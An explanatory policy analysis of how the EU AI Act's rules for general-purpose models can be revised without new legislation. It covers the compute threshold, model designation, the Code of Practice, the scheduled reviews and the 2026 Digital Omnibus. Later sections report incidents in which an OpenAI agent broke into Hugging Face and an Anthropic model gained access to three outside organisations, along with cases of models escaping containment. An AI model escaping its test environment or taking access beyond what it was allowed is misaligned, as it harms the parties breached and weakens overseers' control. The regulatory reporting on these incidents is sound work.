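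The Commission held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025 on its guidelines for general-purpose models, not on a new threshold. The guidelines, published on 18 July, kept the threshold at 10^25 and mentioned the power to amend it.

At the end of that month, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would tell member states on 18 September, at a meeting of the European AI Board, about its plans for updating the threshold. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already had a rebuttal procedure, so they may have wanted an easier one.

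The Commission could have proposed changing the threshold through ordinary legislation in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. CCIA, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal missed an opportunity to raise an "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025).

In early February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year. The list included a review of the compute threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, found that the same document gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. It was unclear whether the criteria would therefore have to wait until 2027. Officials apparently planned to review the threshold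 first and leave at least some of the work on other measures for later.

Two months after that, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote on 9 April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The Omnibus became law in July without changing Article 51, and the threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began in August.

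There is no public sign that the Commission has since adopted a delegated act under Article 51(3), published a draft or opened a consultation on a new figure, though it may have an internal draft. In its FAQ, the Commission accepts that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", so its inaction implies that it either thinks 10^25 still reflects the state of the art or hasn't made up its mind. The first position would be hard to defend after a study for its own science service recommended a threshold ten times as high.

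### Adapting the rule without surprising companies

In the April article, Bertuzzi presented the dispute as a test of how far the EU can adapt its rules and still keep them predictable. Companies have a reasonable interest in stability. According to Erben and colleagues, they start planning the infrastructure for a large model three to 12 months before training, which takes another two to six months. A company that had planned a model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below the threshold would have good reason to complain if the Commission cut it to 5 × 10^24 halfway through.

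Raising the threshold causes much less trouble of this kind because it removes duties. It would mainly hurt companies that had already paid to comply and then had to compete with others that would never have to pay. Predictability therefore justifies giving long notice before lowering the threshold, but it is a weak reason to delay raising it.

Leaving the threshold alone also creates uncertainty, because companies have known since 2024 that it would probably change but don't know when. A provider whose model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to decide whether to hire people for duties that might no longer apply next year.

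This is more urgent because nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list came out before 2 August 2025, which gives their providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a higher threshold were in force by then, many of them would never have to carry out the upper-tier duties for those models. To meet that date on the seven-month schedule estimated earlier, the Commission would need a first draft by late December 2026.

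Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators review the threshold twice a year and publish non-binding forecasts of where it is heading so that companies can plan. To last six months, each new threshold would have to allow for a doubling of training compute. The Commission could review the evidence that often, but it could hardly change the threshold twice a year when each delegated act takes seven to ten months. Changing it once a year is more realistic, and each new threshold would then have to allow for four- to fivefold growth in training compute.

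## Other parts of the general-purpose AI rules that can change without a new law

Changing the compute threshold affects every provider at once. The Commission can also place a single model in the upper tier, amend the lists of what providers must document, and refine the rules through a code of practice and guidelines. Some of these steps don't need consent from Parliament or the Council.

### Designating a single model

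Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) let the Commission designate a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission judges this by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or related figures such as the cost of training;
- the types of input and output (biological sequences are one example) and the state of the art for each type;
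- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum score. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled model with a low compute figure based on its benchmark results and reach. Parliament and the Council cannot veto a designation, so the Commission could designate a model much faster than it could set a new threshold, which would take seven to ten months.

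A designated provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but only after six months and only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, subject to the same veto as a change to the threshold. It could, for instance, name particular benchmarks or replace the figure of 10,000 business users. It couldn't remove the comparison with the most advanced models, because that is in the articles of the Act, not the annex. Hacker and colleagues criticise the annex because its criteria, though broad, still serve a definition of systemic risk that covers only frontier models. There is no public sign that the Commission has updated the annex, which was among its lower priorities for 2026.

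The Commission can designate a model only if it knows about it. Under recital 112, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks after its model reaches the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Providers have no such duty for models below the threshold.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, is supposed to help with this. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier, and a simple majority must approve the alert. The alert has to include the relevant facts and a justification. The Commission can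 then demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it, but it makes the final decision itself.

If a third of its members (20 of 60) agree, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

The panel started late. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before the AI Office got its enforcement powers. Applications closed that September, but the Commission did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel existed for only the last two months of the period it was meant to cover.

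The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* on 25 November. Neither Commission page mentions a qualified alert.

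As of early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not designated any model or published the list of upper-tier models that Article 52(6) requires. The list should include models above the compute threshold as well as designated ones, so the lack of designations doesn't explain why there is no list. Article 52(6) sets no deadline and lets the Commission withhold trade secrets, but the names of well-known commercial models are already public. Without the list, outsiders have to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's to guess which providers have the extra duties.

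### Could the Commission designate ESM3?

ESM3, made by the company EvolutionaryScale, is a family of AI models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords about its function, and the model predicts the rest. The models are useful for developing vaccines and treatments, but they might also help someone develop a biological weapon.

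For that reason, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should designate ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and experimentally untested. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

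Training ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold, so the compute presumption doesn't apply. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. That is almost certainly a mistake. They report 771 billion tokens of training data, and the usual approximation then gives

C ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

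The same calculation gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. That version would reach the reported figure if EvolutionaryScale trained on the data a little more than twice. The correction weakens the case for the small version, which the paper focuses on because a malicious user could run it without supervision. Users can access the larger versions only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

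The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not be one. It doesn't meet the rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, because it generates proteins rather than language, images or video. The small version also seems to fall well short of the rule's 10^23 FLOP threshold. The Commission justifies the focus on language by arguing that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models that don't qualify include models of physical systems.

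There are also decent arguments that ESM3 is a general-purpose model. Recital 98 of the Act treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, and even the small version of ESM3 has that many parameters. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that the legislators had biology models in mind, though they might also have been thinking of language models that can read DNA. The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

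The Commission would then have to show that ESM3 is equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models. It could point out that Annex XIII refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, and that ESM3 is a frontier model for protein design. EvolutionaryScale could reply that ESM3 can't do most of what a leading language model does. It is hard to predict which side would win.

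Qureshi and colleagues would have the Commission designate ESM3 on a broad reading of "general-purpose" and preferably revise its guidelines soon afterwards. Revising the guidelines first would be safer, because a company could reasonably object to a designation that contradicted them. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models that aren't general-purpose. That would be the most reliable fix, but it requires a new law. Updating Annex XIII wouldn't be enough, because the definition of a general-purpose model is in Article 3.

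Even a valid designation would do little about the small version of ESM3, because people have already downloaded it. Designation would be more useful for ESM3's successors, whose developers could still restrict access.

### Changing what providers must document

Annex XI lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, such as the model's architecture, training data, training compute and energy use. Providers in the upper tier must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing. Annex XII lists the information a provider must give to companies that build on its model.

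Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend both annexes in response to technological developments. Under Article 53(5), it can also set methods for measuring and calculating the figures in Annex XI, so that officials can compare and verify them. The Commission exercises both powers through delegated acts. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Digital Omnibus, these powers have the same veto procedure and five-year term as the power to change the threshold.

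The Commission could use these powers to close some of the gaps in the evidence about the threshold. For example, it could require each provider to record which other models' outputs it trained on, and how much compute those models took. It could also ask how much run-time compute a model used to get its best test scores. Officials would then have a much better idea of which models below the threshold deserved a closer look. The Commission could also remove items from the lists if they turned out to be useless.

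Even if Annex XI required providers to describe how they would shut a model down, a provider with no way of doing so could comply by stating that it had none. The AI Office also sees the documentation only when it asks for it. There is no public sign that the Commission has used either power, and it has no deadline for doing so.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states providers' duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how providers can fulfil them. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) calls the Code key to the Act's implementation. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers in the upper tier.

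Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces this rule from Article 55. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

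*Article 56* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes of practice "as appropriate", in particular as new standards emerge, but sets no date for this. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part in drafting, and civil society and academics may support the work. Neither Parliament nor the Council has a veto. If nobody revises the Code, the 2025 text remains in place.

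A revision may make the Code stricter or more lenient, but the AI Office must aim for it to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The need for companies' consent limits how strict the Code can become in practice. Nothing in Article 56 commits a company that signed one version to the next, so a company that disliked a new version could presumably refuse to sign it.

The Commission does not seem to have revised the Code by December 2026, but it has published advice on how to read it. In October it released *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of the commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risks. The Code requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The study builds a checklist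 from the commitment's wording and good practice in other safety-critical industries. Such advice lets the Commission make a vague commitment more concrete without negotiating a new text.

### How the Digital Omnibus changed Article 56(6)

Article 56(6) governs how officials assess codes of practice. The Omnibus replaced it in July 2026. The table compares the old text, taken from Mishcon de Reya's copy, with the new text.

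| Question | Before the Omnibus | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors whether codes achieve their objectives? | AI Office and AI Board | Commission and AI Board |
| Who assesses whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55? | AI Office and AI Board together | Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
| Who publishes the assessment of whether a code is adequate? | AI Office and AI Board | Commission |
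| Can the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU? | Yes, by implementing act | No, the Omnibus deleted this power |

Replacing the AI Office with the Commission changes little, because the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. The change to the AI Board's role matters more. The Board, which represents the member states, used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office. Now it gives an opinion that the Commission must take seriously but may reject, so the Commission can approve of a revised code even if most governments have doubts about it.

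The deleted power involved an implementing act, a binding Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying a law. A committee of national representatives votes on such acts. The legislators explained in recital 41 of the Omnibus that an implementing act was not strictly necessary for codes, since codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

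The new system is probably better for keeping the Code current. If the Commission had approved the Code by implementing act, it might have needed another act, and another committee vote, for every significant revision. But the Commission can no longer give the Code any force beyond the companies that sign it. It was never clear how much force "general validity" would have added, because the Commission apparently never used the power.

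The Omnibus kept a stronger power in Article 56(9), which lets the Commission adopt "common rules" for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. These rules also require an implementing act and a committee vote, but they would bind every provider, including companies that refused to sign the code. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate in August 2025, so the Commission cannot adopt common rules for now. It must keep monitoring the Code, though, and could adopt them if the Code failed to keep up. That possibility also gives companies a reason to accept a reasonable revision of the Code.

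### The Commission's guidelines

The July 2025 guidelines are the easiest part of the rules to change. The Commission can revise them without anyone else's agreement, as Qureshi and colleagues point out, and has no deadline for doing so. The AI Office also answers companies' questions in an online FAQ, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

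The guidelines are not binding, but they contain several rules that determine who has which duties, including the 10^23 rule of thumb, the one-third rule for fine-tuning, and the rules for counting training compute. The Commission needs a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold, but it can change how companies count compute towards it by publishing new guidelines.

Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a large model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The small model is below the threshold today because the large model's compute doesn't count. If new guidelines counted it, the total would be 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the small model would be in the upper tier. For distilled models, this would have much the same effect as sharply lowering the threshold, but Parliament and the Council would have no chance to object.

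The Commission would be taking a legal risk, because Article 51(2) refers to the compute used for a model's own training, and a court might decide that another model's training doesn't count toward the total. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, so a provider harmed by a new interpretation could challenge a decision based on it. Guidance works best where the Act is ambiguous and the Commission's reading is reasonable.

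There is no public sign that the Commission has revised the guidelines since July 2025, even though some of their numbers depend on technology that has changed a good deal.

### What still needs a new law

Article 97 lists every provision of the Act that the Commission may change or supplement by delegated act. For general-purpose models, the list covers the threshold and its benchmarks, the designation criteria, and the documentation rules. It does not include the upper-tier duties in Article 55, the limits on fines, or the definitions in Article 3. The Commission therefore cannot raise the maximum fine above 3% of turnover, require companies to get official approval before releasing a model, or make independent audits a separate legal duty.

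Verfassungsblog (2025) criticized a draft of the Code on the grounds that a code may clarify the Act's obligations but not redefine them. The article also notes that implementing acts, unlike delegated acts, cannot amend or supplement a law. The same limit would apply to the common rules under Article 56(9).

Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks but does not list them, though Recital 110 gives examples, including help with making weapons and problems in keeping models under human control. The existing duty can therefore cover a new kind of cyberattack or a new way of evading oversight, as long as it fits the definition of systemic risk. The Commission can then describe good precautions in guidance or a revised code.

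The AI Office is now testing how far the duty reaches. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. The Office sent them because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The questions cover every case in which a model escaped containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since.

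*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) notes that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers disagree on the point (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Article 55 mentions risks from development, which favours the AI Office. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The answer may therefore depend on whether the model is already on the market. The exclusion is hard to apply to a released model such as OpenAI's flagship, Sol, which Stan reported was one of the two models in the Hugging Face case. It fits an unreleased model much better, and the Commission can't remove it by guidance.

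The Commission could use a revised code to recommend that providers be able to shut down their models, and in a serious case it could order corrective measures. But if it interpreted the duty to reduce risks as requiring a shutdown mechanism, a provider could answer that it controls the risk in another way, for example by limiting what the model can access. To require every provider to have a shutdown mechanism regardless of its other precautions, legislators would have to amend the Act.

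The duty also applies to each provider and each upper-tier model separately. Hacker and colleagues describe systemic risks that come from several models at once. For example, similar models used by different financial firms could all react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. Perhaps none of those models would be dangerous alone, and some might come from providers outside the upper tier. The Commission can ask upper-tier providers to consider how their models interact with others, but it cannot use guidance to require other providers to reduce systemic risk.

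## The scheduled reviews, and how the Act was amended in 2026

None of the Commission's powers over the general-purpose rules comes with a deadline. Article 112 does set dates. It requires the Commission to review parts of the Act on a schedule and report to Parliament and the Council. A review can't change a rule by itself, though it can lead to a delegated act or a proposal for a new law. This table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 112*:

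| First due | Repeated | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Every year | The list of prohibited practices (Article 5) and the list of high-risk uses (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Whether Annex III needs new or wider areas, which AI systems need transparency rules, and how well supervision works |
| 2 August 2028 | No | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
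| 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Progress on standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy, and whether binding measures are needed |
| 2 August 2028 | Every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that aren't high-risk |
| 2 August 2029 | Every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |
| 2 August 2031 | No | Enforcement during the Act's first years |

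The annual reviews last as long as the Commission's delegated powers under Article 97, presumably until August 2029, or until 2034 if the powers renew automatically.

### No scheduled look at the threshold before 2029

Each year the Commission must review whether the EU should ban more practices or treat more uses as high-risk. This review doesn't cover the chapter on general-purpose models, so the Commission doesn't have to consider each year whether 10^25 FLOP is still the right threshold or whether the upper-tier duties still fit the risks.

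Some of the 2028 reports cover related questions. The report on the AI Office could conclude that the Office needs more staff or stronger powers over providers. The report on energy standards covers general-purpose models directly, but only their energy use.

The first scheduled evaluation broad enough to include the threshold and the duties is therefore the general one, due on 2 August 2029, four years after the duties began to apply. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs would then use more than ten thousand times the threshold. Growth may well slow before then, but a threshold that depended on this evaluation to stay current would be useless long before 2029. Article 112 doesn't list the threshold among the things the evaluation must cover, so the Commission could give it as little as a paragraph.

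The date is also awkward because Europeans elect a new Parliament in June 2029, and a new Commission normally takes office late in the year. The outgoing Commission would have to finish the report within weeks of the election and would probably leave any proposal to its successor. Even if the Commission published a proposal with the report, the new law would take effect in April 2030 at the pace of the Digital Omnibus, or in late 2032 at the pace of the original Act.

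The Commission can act before any of these dates. Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments to the Act "if necessary", taking particular account of technological developments.

The AI Office also follows the technology informally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 the Office presented an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders. The AI Board received a similar update two days later. These briefings are probably more useful for judging the threshold than anything the annual review collects, but Article 112 doesn't require the Office to publish them or draw conclusions from them.

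### Which changes need a new law

The two lists in the annual review differ in how easily they can be changed. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Under Article 7, the Commission can add, modify or remove uses by delegated act, subject to the same veto procedure as changes to the threshold.

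To add or modify a use, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. It has to consider, among other things, the purpose of the system, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. These conditions somewhat favour keeping uses on the list.

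For example, the annex already covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the Commission found that software for screening tenants was just as risky, it could probably add that software under essential services. It couldn't add a ninth area, such as mental health, without a new law, and it doesn't have to review the areas until 2028.

Only a new law can change the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. This seems right, because a ban is the strictest measure in the Act and deciding what to ban is a political choice. But if the Commission finds a gap in Article 5, it can only propose a law and wait for it to pass.

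### The first annual review

The European Commission published its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on 20 May 2026. It recommended no immediate change to either list but flagged one potential gap in the bans and several other practices to monitor.

The Act contains criteria for changing Annex III but none for changing Article 5, so the Commission worked out its own. It would consider a new ban only if two conditions were met:

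- AI practices that Article 5 doesn't cover are undermining EU values or fundamental rights.
- Other EU laws leave a gap that the Act needs to fill.

The second condition is hard to meet because the EU has laws on data protection, consumer protection, online platforms, cybersecurity and many other areas. But the Commission acknowledged that these laws may partly cover a practice without fully addressing it.

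For evidence, the Commission asked the member states, held a public consultation and went through a database of AI incidents.

Most of the member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They thought any change would be premature because the bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody could enforce them yet, and the high-risk rules didn't apply yet.

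This is a good reason to wait before judging whether the existing rules work, but a weaker reason not to add a use to Annex III, because the legal test is how much harm the use could do, and officials can study that before enforcing anything. Governments could also tell the Commission that it is too early in both 2026 and 2027, because the high-risk rules for Annex III now start in December 2027.

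A few governments suggested changes. One wanted the Commission to consider banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing laws seemed to cover the risk, but it agreed to monitor the matter. This was more than a year before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. The suggested ban probably wouldn't have covered that case, because nobody built the agent to spread malware.

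Another government asked about chatbots that offer mental health support without being medical devices. The Commission found that most of them don't fit any use in Annex III, although the most harmful ones might fall under existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. It decided to collect more evidence. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, considers this the most revealing part of the review, because such chatbots have already been linked to deaths in Europe. Since mental health isn't one of Annex III's eight areas, the Commission probably couldn't add most of these chatbots under Article 7.

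The Commission received 547 responses to its public consultation between 6 June and 18 July 2025. Companies sent 150 of them, civil society organisations 56 and consumer organisations five. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% wanted to extend Annex III or questioned whether it needed new areas. Most didn't support removing any existing bans or anything from Annex III.

The Commission also reported that a significant number of respondents considered the lists sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. The consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, so many people may have skipped the question because they wanted to comment on something else. The figures show how many people asked for changes, but they are poor evidence that the others were content.

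Respondents' most common concerns included:

- emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration, where some wanted a ban (the Act bans it at work and in schools);
- designs that manipulate users or make a service addictive;
- AI companions and mental health chatbots;
- AI that screens tenants, prices types of insurance other than life and health, or collects debts;
- AI in critical infrastructure that isn't a safety component.

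The Commission put all of these on its monitoring list. In most cases it either pointed to other rules that might already apply or said it needed more data on actual harm.

### Sorting 3,791 incidents

The incident data came from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) monitor that uses AI to collect incidents, mainly from news reports. The data included 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The table below shows how the Commission sorted them. The Commission gave only approximate shares, so the numbers in the last column are rough.

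| Type of incident | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope or covered well enough by other laws, such as copyright disputes and privacy violations | Almost half | Up to 1,900 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles | About 10% | 380 |
| Unlabelled deepfakes, and risks that hadn't caused any harm | Not stated; the remainder is about 10% | 400 |
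| Possibly related to prohibited practices | About 20% | 760 |
| Possibly related to high-risk areas | About 10% | 380 |

The Commission examined more closely only the last two groups, which made up about 30% of the total. Some of the incidents already fell under a ban or a listed high-risk use, such as facial recognition by surveillance cameras or software that scans job applications. Others seemed less risky than the uses in Annex III, for instance, cameras that detect traffic offences. For some, the Commission had too little information to decide.

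That left a considerable number of incidents that the existing lists didn't clearly cover. Many involved political disinformation, usually deepfakes, which falls within the area of justice and democracy but doesn't clearly match any use listed there. The Commission planned to clarify in guidelines whether some of these incidents count as attempts to influence an election. Others involved scams and financial fraud, which the existing bans may cover if the financial harm is significant enough.

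The clearest gap concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Article 5 already banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission concluded that these bans didn't apply, because the systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. Victims may never use the system or know that it exists.

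The method has obvious weaknesses, most of which the Commission admits. The database reflects what journalists choose to cover, many incidents happened outside Europe, and the summaries are often too short to classify. The method is also better at finding visible harms, like a fake nude that causes a scandal, than hidden ones, like software that quietly rejects tenants. When the Commission says there is little evidence of harm from some use, this may partly reflect where it looked.

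### A late report based on old evidence

The review was about nine months late. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and requires a review once a year after that, so the first was due around August 2025. The Commission wrote that its next review is due in 2026, which makes sense only if the first was due in 2025, although "once a year" could arguably allow a later date.

The date slipped several times. In June 2025, *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had postponed the review because the rules for general-purpose models were more urgent. The review is the only annual one in the Act, and it doesn't cover those models. In March 2026, the Commission expected to finish in April, as *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported, but it took until 20 May.

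Most of the evidence was about a year old by then. The meetings with member states took place in May and June 2025, the incident data ended in late May, and the consultation closed in July. The Commission updated parts of the text, which cites two Commission documents from November 2025. But it added no newer incidents and left out that winter's Grok scandal, the best-known case of the harm the review flagged.

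Even the legal background was out of date. The Commission described the postponement of the high-risk rules as still under negotiation, but Parliament and the Council had already reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. That agreement would also ban the systems the Commission had just identified as a potential gap.

There is no public sign of the second review as of early December 2026. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, which covers the latest meetings of the AI Board and the Advisory Forum in some detail, doesn't mention it. The review is four months late if it was due two years after the Act entered into force, but the Commission still has a few weeks if it was due by the end of 2026.

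If the Commission misses the date, there is no automatic consequence and the two lists stay as they are. Parliament, the Council or a member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but the lawsuit would probably take longer than the delay.

### The Digital Omnibus, from proposal to law

While the first review was overdue, the Commission proposed to amend the Act for a different reason. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for them in 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

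On 19 November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider drive to simplify EU law. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start once enough standards were available, or on fixed final dates at the latest. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that this would have let the Commission start the rules before those dates if it decided that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this because companies wouldn't have known when the rules would start, and made the final dates the starting dates instead.

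The proposal didn't include a ban on sexual deepfakes. The ban came later, after xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok in late December 2025 and users quickly began making sexualised images of real women and girls. The non-profit AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 of these images on 5 and 6 January alone, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

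Spain proposed adding a ban to the Omnibus. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim in comments due by 26 February, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), though Belgium said the ban shouldn't delay the rest of the law. Finland opposed adding new bans because of the risk of delay, since companies needed to know well before August which rules would apply to them. According to The Next Web, France also pushed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined Spain and France in threatening to block the Omnibus without it.

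The Council adopted its position, including the ban, on 13 March. Two parliamentary committees backed a similar ban five days later, according to Niestadt (2026), in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The two institutions reached their provisional agreement on 7 May, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) records. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July. (The Parliament's timeline says that both adopted it on 29 May, but the law itself gives the June dates.)

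The whole process took a little over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The legislators probably hurried mainly because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started on 2 August without the standards. The dates in Article 112 create no such pressure, because nothing happens if the Commission misses them.

### What the Omnibus changed

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company may not put a system on the market if it is intended to generate such material, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly do so without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A person or organisation using a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such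 material.

The second rule for companies matters most for general-purpose tools, since the maker of an ordinary image generator rarely intends it to produce abuse. According to the recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from generating the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that it will. As available safeguards improve, companies will have to improve theirs without an amendment to the Act, whereas the 10^25 threshold does not adjust in this way.

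The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the Code of Practice will remain the main guide to compliance for some time.

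**New delegated powers.** The Omnibus created three, and two of them come with dates:

| Power | Direction | Date | If the Commission does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit high-risk requirements where product-safety laws give equal or better protection | Only loosens, without reducing overall protection | Must adopt by 2 August 2027 | Companies have to follow overlapping rules |
| Add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law | Adds requirements | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | AI in machinery lacks the corresponding requirements |
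| Update the list of AI types used when approving the bodies that check high-risk systems | Either | None | The current list stays |

The Commission needs the power over machinery because the Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act, which will leave a gap in the rules if the Commission fails to act. The legislators evidently thought this was too important to leave without a deadline. They could also have set a deadline for the compute threshold, for example by requiring the Commission to confirm or change the figure every two years.

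Dates like these don't guarantee action, but courts can enforce them. An earlier law required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 on how to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the General Court ruled in December 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. A case over Article 51(3) would be less clear, because the challenger would first have to persuade a court that a new threshold had become "necessary".

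**The AI Office gained more power.** It now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok fits both descriptions, so the AI Office would presumably enforce the new ban against xAI. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but sets no amount.

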